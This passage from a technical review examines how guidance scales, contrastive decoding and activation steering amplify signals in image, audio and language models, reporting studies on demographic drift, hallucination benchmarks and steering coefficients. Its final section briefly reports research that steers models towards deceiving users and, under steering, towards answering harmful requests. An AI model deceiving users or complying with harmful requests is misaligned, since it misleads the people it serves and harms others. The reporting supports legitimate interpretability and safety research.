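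In this example, the contrast appears in the output less often than it should, but it is nearly certain wherever it does appear. Overshoot also takes a different form in text, where the equivalent of a pixel brighter than white would be a more extreme word, such as "violet" or "neon". A plausibility constraint can block such a word, but a guided image has no equally simple test for each pixel.

### Demographic drift

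Captions don't specify most of what appears in a picture, and the unspecified details can change with the guidance scale. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three generators to make face photos of people in 33 occupations, with prompts that didn't mention gender. They used five scales for each generator and 100 images per occupation, and repeated this with three random seeds. An automatic classifier then labelled each face as male or female.

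Drift here is the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across the scales tested. It averaged 15.9 percentage points on FLUX.2, with scales from 1 to 5, and 9.9 points on Stable Diffusion 3, with scales from 1.5 to 7.5 and four wordings of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drifted too, even after other researchers' methods had adjusted it to give a fairer balance at w = 7.5. The balance held near that scale but worsened at others.

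Raising the guidance scale can reduce the majority group's share of images as well as increase it. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women at low and high scales for 25 occupations with known workforce statistics. On FLUX.2, guidance increased the share of the real-world majority in 96% of cases when that majority was male, but in only 40% when it was female. Occupations tended to gain women if their images were more than 63% female at the lowest scale on FLUX.2, or 61% on Stable Diffusion 3, and to lose women below those levels. An occupation that started at 55% female would therefore tend to become more male.

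This happens because guidance subtracts the reference and amplifies only the difference, as it does for tokens. The reference here is the empty prompt, and a dividing line above 60% suggests that it leans towards women. An occupation with a smaller share of women than that looks male by comparison, so guidance pushes its images towards men.

Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the reference. They shifted the embedding of the empty prompt (the list of numbers that represents it inside the generator) in the direction that separates "male" from "female", and left the occupation prompt alone. With a shift towards "male", the dividing line moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. When they chose the shift separately for each prompt, the drift shrank in every model:

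| Generator | Drift with the usual reference | Drift with a shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, four wordings | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adjusted by editing its attention layers | 13.2 | 7.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adjusted by fine-tuning | 19.3 | 9.4 |

The share of women also came closer to half. At the worst scale for each occupation, the share's average distance from 50% fell from 44.3 to 36.0 percentage points on FLUX.2, from 43.0 to 36.6 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 32.5 to 30.8 on unadjusted Stable Diffusion 1.5. Measures of image quality hardly changed.

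The table shows the method's best results, because the experimenters searched for the shift that gave the flattest curve for each prompt. When they had to guess the shift for a new prompt from ten sample images, drift on Stable Diffusion 3 fell only from 9.9 to 8.6. Another weakness is that they dropped faces that the classifier labelled with less than 70% confidence. If higher scales produce more stereotypically male or female faces, this filter will have removed different kinds of image at different scales.

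Kim and colleagues avoided both problems in a controlled experiment. They trained a generator on coloured digits, with red making up between 20% and 80% of the examples depending on the digit. They then used an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier guides the generator. They trained one classifier on the same data and another on data with the colours swapped. The colours of the generated digits drifted in opposite directions under the two classifiers. The generator's own colour balance can't have set the direction, since it was the same in both runs.

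With the digits, about two thirds of the drift under classifier-free guidance happened between the two lowest scales. Kim and colleagues suggest this is one reason the shifted reference helped unadjusted Stable Diffusion 1.5 so little, since the sweep for that model started at 2.5. An auditor who finds little change between w = 5 and w = 10 may wrongly conclude that the result is stable, because most of the drift may have happened at lower scales.

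The pattern was even less regular with four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3. The majority group's share grew for authors and shrank for singers and scientists, and for photographers two groups' shares grew at once. A drift that depends on the reference in this way is poor evidence of what the model associates with a caption. If the drift changes when the auditor picks another reasonable reference, the first result described the caption and the reference together.

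### Is the difference about the caption?

So far we have treated the difference as information about the caption, perhaps badly scaled. Backour and colleagues tested the stronger idea that it carries information the captioned prediction is missing. If it does, adding more of it should bring the prediction closer to the true image. They added noise to real photographs, had the models predict the clean originals, and measured the error at different guidance scales.

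In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published guidance scale of 4.5 increased the prediction error at every step, by up to four times. The scale with the lowest error was below 1 at every step except the first, and it was at most 1 across most of the models and kinds of guidance tested. The estimation analysis would predict this for a noisy signal that has not been weakened.

The samples still improve. To find out what the difference consists of, Backour and colleagues trained two small networks on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures. The networks were identical except for their random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their training data. Any part of the difference that depends on the seed must therefore be an accident of training, while the part both networks share could be information about the label or a shared mistake. They used a much larger network as a stand-in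 for the truth. They also turned guidance on at w = 2 in one range of noise levels at a time, and used FID, a standard score, to measure how closely the generated pictures matched real ones as a group.

| | Above σ ≈ 5 | Below σ ≈ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared size of the difference | 15 times the model's own error | smaller than the model's own error |
| What it contains | almost entirely label information | a seed-dependent share that grows from 17% to 42% |
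| Effect of guidance there on FID | worse | 4–10% better |

Guidance therefore did harm where the difference was nearly pure information about the label, and helped where the model's own errors were larger than the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that amplification works by emphasizing the condition. It is also hard to reconcile with the high-dimensional theory of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, in which guidance helps early, at high noise, and has no effect later. That theory assumes perfect networks, which have no errors to amplify.

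Even at the lowest noise levels, 58% of the difference was the same for both seeds, so the result doesn't show that the difference is mostly noise. Some of that 58% is probably a shared mistake, because the prediction without a label gets only a small part of the training and fits the data less well, but the experiment can't show how much. The networks were also small and had one sixteenth of the usual training for their type, so a better model might have less error in the difference. The fourfold error increase comes from a full-size commercial model and doesn't depend on this experiment.

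### Restoring lost variety

If guidance makes each prediction less accurate, something else must explain why the pictures improve. Backour and colleagues point out that an average varies less than the things it averages. When a noisy picture could be a dog facing either way, the average is a blur with no clear head. Accurate predictions are therefore too smooth, and a sampler that takes a limited number of steps never fully restores the missing variation. Guidance increases the variation in the predictions until it matches that of real pictures.

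This gives a rule for choosing the scale w, which is to match the total variance of the guided predictions for noised data to that of the clean data. The rule gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the published value is 7.5, and 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the published value is 4.5. Across eleven generators of images, video, sound, movement and simulated worlds, the rule's scales had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the published ones, with no tuning. Designers seem to have picked the published scales largely by eye, so the rule predicts well what looks right to people.

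The harder question is where the extra variation comes from. Backour and colleagues suggest that it comes from the models' errors. A network never learns the exact average. Near any given input it has in effect averaged a limited number of training examples, m, so its prediction misses by a random amount with 1/m of the variance of the possible clean pictures. If the stronger prediction averages m₁ examples and the weaker one m₀, and their errors are independent, the guided prediction has an error variance of

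w²/m₁ + (1 − w)²/m₀

as a fraction of the variance of the possible pictures. Suppose that m₁ is 40 and m₀ is 20. The error is smallest at w = 2/3, which blends the two predictions. The variance reaches 1, the full variety of possible pictures, at w ≈ 4.3. One pair of networks therefore has a best scale below 1 for accuracy and above 4 for realistic variety.

In this account, the added detail has the right statistical shape for a picture, but neither the caption nor the noisy input determines it. If content were added to a readout in the same way, it would be invented, because it would be plausible but come from the errors of two predictions. The right shape is essential, since every quality measure got worse when Backour and colleagues restored the missing variance in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with random noise that did not depend on the current picture.

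The direct evidence for this mechanism is narrow. It comes from training 1,024 tiny networks at each of several data sizes on points in two dimensions, where the errors scattered in the predicted shape. The same test is impractical on a commercial image generator, which would have to be retrained about a thousand times. The account also implies that the total denoising error should at most double at the matched scale, but the measured increase was as high as fourfold. Part of the gap may come from using one scale for every step, and part from label information, which Backour and colleagues say their account of classifier-free guidance leaves out.

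Another of their experiments compared two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a generator trained on different pictures. They pushed each one away from the other, and both improved on two measures of quality, while every blend of the two was worse than either model alone. A better output therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned more than the reference, since each of these models would have to have learned more than the other. The variance account can explain both improvements, because stretching the difference restores variety in either direction. Some other pairs of models behaved the same way, but not all did.

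The best scale also depends on what the user wants. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it ranged from 1, for covering the full variety of real pictures, to 11.5, for matching the caption according to an automatic score. FID, which measures how close the pictures are as a group to real photographs, was best at 1.6. But in a blind comparison with 1,458 votes from 41 people, viewers preferred pictures made at 4.14 to those made at 1.6. An auditor who raises the scale until the readout is vivid and clear is applying the same preference, and would probably stop well above the most accurate setting.

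### Working backwards from an amplified picture

Even if guidance exaggerates in a known way, the exaggeration may be hard to undo. Image editors attempt something similar when they run a sampler in reverse, from a finished picture to the noise that would have produced it, so that they can change the caption and generate the picture again. This process, called inversion, becomes unreliable at high guidance scales. The one-dimensional example from Pfrommer and colleagues shows why, because its exact formula can be run in both directions.

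Suppose a sample of 8.1 was generated at γ = 3. Inverting it at γ = 3 correctly recovers a starting noise of about 0.67. Inverting it at γ = 1 gives 5.2, a value that real noise would exceed roughly once in ten million draws. So the user needs to know the scale used to generate the sample, and a wrong one may give a clearly implausible answer.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Take an ordinary, unguided picture at 3 and invert it at γ = 3. The recovered noise is 0.0006. Every picture between 2 and 4, about two thirds of the cluster, ends up with a noise value between 0.00006 and 0.0042. The differences between these pictures still exist in principle, but they are now too small to survive ordinary errors:

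| | Inversion at γ = 1 | Inversion at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise recovered from a picture at 3 | 0.67 | 0.0006 |
| Picture regenerated after an error of +0.01 in that noise | 3.02 | 4.5 |

At γ = 3, an error of only −0.001 sends the regenerated picture to the other cluster, near −3. Pfrommer and colleagues' bounds allow this squeezing to grow exponentially with the scale. Real inversion makes small errors at every step because it has to use the prediction for the current picture in place of the one for the next picture, which is not yet known. Guidance then multiplies the errors in the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions.

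Recovering a latent from an amplified readout is harder than this in several ways. The auditor wants to recover the original content as well as the noise, and different combinations of original values and scale can produce the same readout. A cluster at 9 could be a true 3 amplified by a factor of three, a true 1 amplified by a factor of nine, or an unamplified 9. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know both the scale and the reference, since the scale multiplies the distance from the reference. A text readout also records a choice of words, which is much coarser than a number with two decimal places. "Intensely violet" could have come from a strong purple at a low scale or a faint one at a high scale. An auditor who still has the latent can run the readout again at w = 1, which is far more reliable than trying to calculate the unamplified text from the amplified one.

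## Does contrastive decoding bring out evidence or only change the answers?

Pushing either of two image generators away from the other during sampling can improve its pictures, so a better picture doesn't prove that the difference between them contained missing information. Researchers can check this more closely in language models, whose answers are often short. If they know the right answer, they can measure whether the contrast raised its probability more than it raised the probabilities of wrong answers.

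### What each reference is supposed to remove

In the original contrastive decoding, the small model is meant to contribute mostly generic habits, such as repetition and common phrases, so that subtracting it leaves what only the large model has learned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to removing background noise from a recording. The comparison assumes that the noise track contains no speech, but a small model also gets many things right, and subtracting it penalises those too, as happened to "bees". *LightReasoner* (2025) adds that the method needs a large gap in ability between the two models.

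Later versions contrast a model with itself. Context-aware decoding is meant to isolate what a document contributes. DoLa, which is meant to make answers more factual, compares the model's last layer with an earlier one. It converts the earlier layer's activation into token probabilities and favours the tokens whose probability rose most between that layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in the later layers.

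Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested DoLa on ten models with multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on the first Llama model, which the original study had used, and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. It didn't change on five models and fell on three. They also plotted the probabilities of the right and wrong answers at each layer and found that both began to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer boosts both.

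Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found much the same in Mistral-7B, where confident answers, right or wrong, settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers. They tried layer contrast and four other fixes that need no retraining, and none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the confident correct answers. *PruneCD* (2025) also found the early-layer contrast too weak to correct false answers. It instead contrasts the model with a weaker version of itself that skips eight middle layers but runs all the others, including the last.

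### A push towards "yes"

Models that answer questions about pictures provide a better test, because people have already labelled the objects in the pictures. Each method degrades the reference differently. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the picture with the lowest attention scores. The degraded reference should name objects that aren't in the picture, based on learned associations, so subtracting it should remove those errors. The usual strength is α = 1, or w = 2.

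Yin and colleagues tested this on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer to half of them is "yes". They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of photographs. In the harder set, the absent objects are ones the model is likely to expect.

| | No contrast | VCD | VCD's reference alone |
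|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set: accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| Easier set: share of "yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 28.2% |
| Harder set: accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| Harder set: share of "yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 41.3% |

The reference mostly answered "no" and didn't invent objects, so there was little invented content to subtract. Subtracting it pushed the answers towards "yes", which helped where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had done so too often.

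Yin and colleagues then tried two crude substitutes that make no second pass over the picture. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the easier set, they scored 87.6% and 89.6%, and VCD scored between them. With a larger LLaVA model, both beat VCD. A bias towards "yes" could therefore produce VCD's whole gain, though these results don't show that it did.

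To tell, we need to know which answers the contrast changed. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how it shifted the same 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 9,000 POPE questions. Their counts imply that greedy decoding missed 1,047 of the 4,500 objects that were present and invented 257 of the 4,500 that were absent. About four fifths of the errors were wrong "no" answers, so almost any push towards "yes" could have corrected many of them.

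VCD pushed 96.5% of the 257 inventions further towards "yes". The average push was 3.3 in log-odds for inventions and 3.6 for correct "yes" answers. Given one invention and one correct "yes", someone who knew only the size of each push could pick out the invention 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The figure was 64% for ICD and 69% for SID. Bendre and colleagues also built an artificial push from a probe for object presence in the activations. It scored 88%, so the test can detect a useful contrast.

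They also replaced each question's push with the method's average push, which can't carry information about a particular picture. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. Greedy decoding without a push scored 85.5%. On these questions, the part of VCD's contrast that varied from picture to picture lowered accuracy overall.

Bendre and colleagues explain this by cancellation. A probe could still detect which objects were present from the reference's activations, and the subtraction removes information that appears on both sides. This is convincing for ICD, which leaves the picture intact. The probe scored 0.94 on its reference, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Cancellation explains less about VCD, because noise reduced the probe's score to 0.78. The two sides therefore differed in what they encoded, yet the final contrast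 hardly separated invented objects from real ones.

### The constraint without the contrast

These methods usually include a plausibility constraint, which can improve accuracy on its own when the model samples its answers. Yin and colleagues tested the constraint without any contrast on three models and three sets of questions. It added 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points in their results table, although they give the gain as about 2.5% in the text. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, the constraint alone added 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. All three methods include the constraint, so the contrast itself raised accuracy by about 0.6 points in VCD and lowered it by about 0.2 in SID and 0.5 in ICD.

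Bendre and colleagues repeated the comparison with full descriptions of 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better. The constraint kept only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token.

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
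| VCD with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On Qwen and InternVL, adding either contrast to the constraint led to more inventions. On LLaVA, SID did slightly better than the constraint alone, but this may be chance. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's contrast with random noise of the same average and spread, the score was 51.4. Noise contains no information about the picture, so a two-point advantage over the constraint alone is weak evidence that SID's contrast contains any.

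For a yes-or-no question, the constraint often leaves one option, so sampling becomes close to greedy decoding, as both studies conclude. Their conclusion is overstated for longer text. On LLaVA, the overlap in vocabulary with the greedy description was 34% for plain sampling and 41% with the constraint at its usual setting. Yet on Qwen, the same setting gained 7.7 of the 8.4 points that greedy decoding gains over sampling. Most of the benefit seems to come from excluding unlikely words, and the rest of the wording can vary. An amplified readout that uses the constraint should therefore be compared with an unamplified readout that also uses it.

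### Does the contrast favour the right candidate?

Bendre and colleagues also looked at the object words in the descriptions. The contrast had raised the scores of most of the invented objects the models wrote, but this sample is biased, since some of those words appear only because the contrast raised them. So they widened the check to the ten most likely tokens at each step, including those the model didn't choose. On Qwen and InternVL, SID mostly raised the scores of both real and invented objects, which they count as a failure.

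That standard is too strict, because only the gap between real and invented objects matters. SID raised real objects more than invented ones in all three models. On Qwen, for example, it raised real objects by an average of 0.57 and invented ones by 0.23, and on InternVL by 1.08 and 0.43. VCD did not consistently favor either.

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, CONCOR, to measure this gap directly. It has 2,000 photographs, each with a five-option question about which object is present. In the main version, one option is correct, and the four wrong ones include objects that often appear in similar scenes and objects that rarely do. The researchers record all five logits at the first answer token, before any constraint applies. Their contrastive grounding margin is the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change in the wrong options' logits. A positive margin means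 the contrast raised the correct option's logit relative to the wrong ones. AvisC, a fourth method in the test, also alters the model's internal representation of the picture.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
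| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Whether a larger α helps depends on how often the contrast favors the right answer. ICD's margin is small but nearly always positive, and tripling α improved ICD's results. SID's margin is larger on average but favors the wrong answer on a quarter of the questions. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 wrong answers and spoiled 81 correct ones, and it spoiled more when α was larger. An auditor who knew only the average margins would have expected a larger α to help SID more than ICD.

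A reference that works on one model can fail on another. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD's margin was positive on only 5.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC's average margin was positive on all four models, including in a second version of the test with several correct options.

These results support contrastive decoding more than the POPE experiments do, but they don't yet prove that the difference carried new evidence. The accuracies come from sampled answers, which improve when a model becomes more decisive. A reference that gave all five options the same logit would produce a positive margin whenever the model already scored the correct option above the average of the wrong ones. As with the broccoli colours, it would only boost the option the model already scored highest. Sampled accuracy could rise, but greedy accuracy would stay the same,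 so a greedy comparison can distinguish new evidence from this boost.

The same doubt applies to AvisC's results on POPE. With AvisC, the model found more of the objects that were present (76.0%, up from 74.4%) and invented fewer that were absent (7.0%, down from 8.1%). Chen and colleagues interpret this as genuine suppression of inventions. But in Bendre and colleagues' data, greedy decoding, which uses no contrast, found 76.7% and invented 5.7%, though the two studies may not have used the same questions.

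In one comparison in CONCOR, all five methods made descriptions wordier, with more adjectives, numbers and spatial terms. To test whether such words matter, Chen and colleagues had the model continue from either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. An invented object appeared in 20% of continuations from the neutral opening and 32% from the descriptive one. Contrast can therefore lead to invented objects in longer text without favouring any particular one, because more descriptive wording early on makes later inventions more likely.

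### Where contrast recovers suppressed content

Contrast has worked much better when the reference has a known tendency that blocks the right answer. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. One of their methods uses the same question without the recording as its reference. At w = 2, this raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy at identifying a speaker's emotion from 22.6% to 52.0%, and gender from 67.2% to 88.0%. The baseline was greedy decoding, so less random sampling can't explain the gains.

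Most of the original errors on these two tasks were claims that there was no recording, refusals to answer, or admitted guesses, rather than mistakes about the sound. Without the recording, "Hmm" was nearly always among the most likely first tokens, so the subtraction penalised it. Across all tasks, when the contrast changed the first token of a "no audio" answer, the new answer was correct 56% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the first token stayed the same.

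Contrastive decoding corrected only about a fifth of the confident errors. Two other audio models, which rarely refused or guessed, gained little, and one lost accuracy on a harder test. The method seems to have helped mainly by removing an obstacle to using the recording. Some of the corrections may be lucky guesses, since a model that stops refusing has to choose an option.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, give the clearest text example. They used passages that researchers had altered to contradict well-known facts. When asked who plays Captain Phasma in *Star Wars* and given a passage that names Paige O'Hara, Llama-3.1-8B answers with the real actor, Gwendoline Christie. The faithful answer is O'Hara, even though it is false, because the question is what the passage contains. Similarly, an auditor reading a latent wants to know what it contains, whether or not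 that content is true.

Context-aware decoding corrects the Phasma answer, but its reference is the bare question, which removes both the passage and the instruction to use it. Lee and colleagues separated these changes by using two references. The first kept the passage but included an instruction to ignore it, and the second kept the original instruction but substituted an unrelated passage. They added the difference from the first reference at a strength of 1 and the difference from the second at 0.5. The table shows scores averaged over six models.

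| | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Two references | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, had almost no effect, so the gain must come from something other than reduced randomness, an explanation that was hard to rule out in the picture studies. The two-reference method also slightly improved scores on the ordinary passages, which is evidence against a fixed bias towards one kind of answer.

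Contrasting with the bare question made more correct answers wrong. Asked when the US hockey team won at the Olympics, with a passage that gives 1960, Llama answers correctly without contrast, but with context-aware decoding it returns "not provided". The model can already guess 1960 from the question, so the passage adds little to that answer's probability and the contrast favors other tokens. Of the ordinary answers that sampling got right, context-aware decoding made 7.1% wrong and the two-reference method made 3.7% wrong. When Lee and colleagues doubled the contrast strength, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points for context-aware decoding and was 1.2 points for the two-reference method.

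### A sweep of the scale in text

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, varied the scale from 0, where the passage has no effect, to 2, the usual setting for context-aware decoding. They first asked each model the same question in three wordings to establish its answer without a passage, then supplied a correct or a false passage. The table shows the percentage of exact-match answers on questions where the model's original answer was wrong and the passage was correct.

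| Scale w | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 71 | 66 | 73 |
| 1 | 60 | 91 | 90 |
| 2 | 22 | 71 | 26 |

Accuracy was highest at or below w = 1 on all three models, even though amplification should help most here, where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. By w = 1, the models already gave the passage's answer in most of these conflicts, so there was little suppressed content left to recover. False passages also overrode correct memory. When Llama's memory was right and the passage was wrong, it gave the right answer 92% of the time at w = 0, 4.5% at w = 1 and under 1% at w = 2.

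Some failures at w = 2 are not losses of evidence. Llama kept writing after it had answered. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the passage, which doesn't count as an exact match. Qwen stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores or a website's copyright notice, both unrelated to the question. An auditor might take the notice as a discovery about the training data, and it may well be a real trace of that data, but it isn't evidence about the passage.

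At the same scale, context-aware decoding improved Lee and colleagues' scores on altered passages by 7.8 points. They used instruction-tuned models, gave partial credit on most tasks, and filtered out unlikely tokens after applying the contrast. The models in the table were not instruction-tuned and were scored by exact match. Any of these differences could affect the scores, so a scale that is safe for one model and prompt may not be safe for another.

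### What a better score says about a readout

Suppose an auditor reads 100 latents from prompts about purple broccoli, and amplification raises the share of "purple" answers from 20% to 60%. Every error in this test is a missed purple, so adding the same bonus to "purple" for every latent could produce the same improvement, just as a push towards "yes" did on POPE. If the auditor also includes latents from prompts about green and orange broccoli, a fixed bonus will cause errors on those. A contrast that carries evidence about each latent should raise the correct colour for each one.

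The improvement also has to hold up against greedy decoding and against the constraint alone. Even then, it applies only to content that the reference lacks. If the latent encodes green and the reference already predicts green, the subtraction removes most of the signal for green, much as 1960 became "not provided". An amplified readout that omits green is therefore weak evidence that the latent doesn't encode it.

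## What happens to text as a steering coefficient rises?

Amplifying logits changes the log-odds between two tokens by a fixed amount per unit of α. Steering has no such fixed effect, because every later layer processes the altered activation. Researchers therefore have to try several coefficients and read the text to learn what each one does.

### Building the vector

For N pairs of texts, the averaged difference that Rimsky and colleagues used is

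v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

where h is the activation, x⁺ shows the behaviour and x⁻ shows its opposite. The coefficient multiplies v. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used 128 such pairs and took each activation at the last token of the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that encourage a behaviour and five that discourage it, and combined each with 20 questions.

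A single concept, such as bread, has no obvious opposite, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. This gives a rough scale for the coefficient. A coefficient of 1 adds the difference that asking about bread rather than another word makes at one token. A coefficient of 4 adds four times that difference, and does so at every token the model writes.

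### Why coefficients don't carry over

The same coefficient can push a model by very different amounts, because concept vectors vary in length. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *Did I See It or Think It?* that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers, grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. A coefficient of 4 therefore adds a push about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21. Vectors from the same layer also differ in length. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 500 concept vectors for the same model, with an average length of 4,664, give or take 982. At a coefficient of 4, the push is about 14,700 long for a vector at the low end of that range and 22,600 at the high end.

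The number of steered layers also matters. With vectors rescaled to length 1, Deshpande and colleagues used coefficients of 7 to 19 to steer one layer and 0.4 to 1 to steer all layers.

Like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore set the push as a fraction of the activation's length:

h + α × ‖h‖ × v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the concept vector rescaled to a length of 1. At α = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as the activation. This ratio matters because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so a longer push leaves less room for what was there before. If the push is at right angles to the activation, the original keeps 98% of its strength after rescaling at α = 0.2, 78% at α = 0.8 and 20% at α = 5. In the limit, the later layers receive only the concept vector at that token, whatever the user asked.

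Equal fractions still don't produce equal effects across models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models that take both pictures and text, looking for the strength at which each best identified what they had injected. That strength was 0.2 for Gemma, 0.8 for four others and 1.3 for the last.

### The trait peaks while coherence falls

In the broadest of these sweeps, Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer towards 50 behaviours, such as writing in capitals, deceiving the user and speaking as Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100. Most behaviours grew stronger up to a low or moderate coefficient and then weakened, but a few formatting habits kept getting stronger. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

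Text that no longer makes sense can't express a personality, so the trait can decline even though the vector still works. A low trait score could therefore come from a coefficient that is too low or far too high, and an auditor needs the coherence score to tell which.

Bas and Novak's steered answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence. When they asked two models to play the part instead, relevance averaged 79 and 82, and coherence about 88. The shape of the curve is better supported than the ranking of behaviours, because the ranking changes between tests. Personas such as pirates and vegans reach higher peaks than personality traits in the sweep, but in the final comparison personality traits score 91 and personas 67.

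Steered text can omit facts a model has learned, as tests with famous people show. Llama scored 89 when prompted to speak as a famous person, but 51 when steered towards one. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change the manner of an answer but can't supply facts such as Curie's discovery of radium. Llama evidently had enough of this knowledge to imitate famous people when prompted, so its absence from steered text is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

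Steering towards hallucination worked much better, raising the score by more than 60 points over prompting. This complicates auditing because a vector of unknown meaning may point partly towards hallucination. The steered model would then invent things for reasons unrelated to the content under study.

Bas and Novak also warn that the judge may score caricature higher, because an exaggerated trait is easier to recognise than a subtle one. If so, the peak of the curve marks the strongest caricature that is still readable, and the most realistic version occurs at a lower coefficient.

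The loss of coherence can be abrupt. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, gave Qwen3.5-27B 313 harmful requests while adding vectors from a fine-tuning difference to its first 16 layers:

| Strength | Coherent answers, out of 313 | Average coherence, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94 |
| 3 | 63 | 26 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

In one example at strength 3, the output opened with the same formatting tag four times in a row. At strength 5, no answer was both coherent and harmful, but Cao and colleagues point out that the model had broken down rather than returned to safe behaviour. In another of their experiments, all 313 answers were coherent at strength 3. That experiment used a vector from fine-tuning on secure code and steered only four layers, so either change could explain the difference.

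### Do steered answers become more alike?

Testing for stereotyping requires comparing whole sets of answers. Deshpande and colleagues did this because they wanted to use steered text to train safety classifiers. They steered two sizes of the language model OLMo-2 towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. They built the steering vector in four ways, and for each they tried ten coefficients and generated answers to 100 prompts.

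They measured variety by compressing all the answers from each setting together, as in a zip file, because answers that repeat one another compress further. Variety fell as the coefficient rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. It increased only for sycophancy in the smaller model (+0.73).

Another possible explanation is that strongly steered text gets stuck in loops, which also compress well. Deshpande and colleagues also measured the range of vocabulary within single answers. For toxicity and unfaithfulness, this range hardly changed with the coefficient, so the answers became more like each other without individually becoming much more repetitive. For the other two concepts, the range shrank as well, so loops may explain part of the result.

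This is the most direct evidence here that stronger steering causes stereotyping, but it has gaps. A correlation gives the direction of a change, not its size, so −0.93 could reflect a small or large loss of variety. The answers also changed in length, which affects compression, and cutting them to a common length only partly corrects for this. The measure also doesn't show which version of a concept the answers converged on, and it may not be the most typical one.

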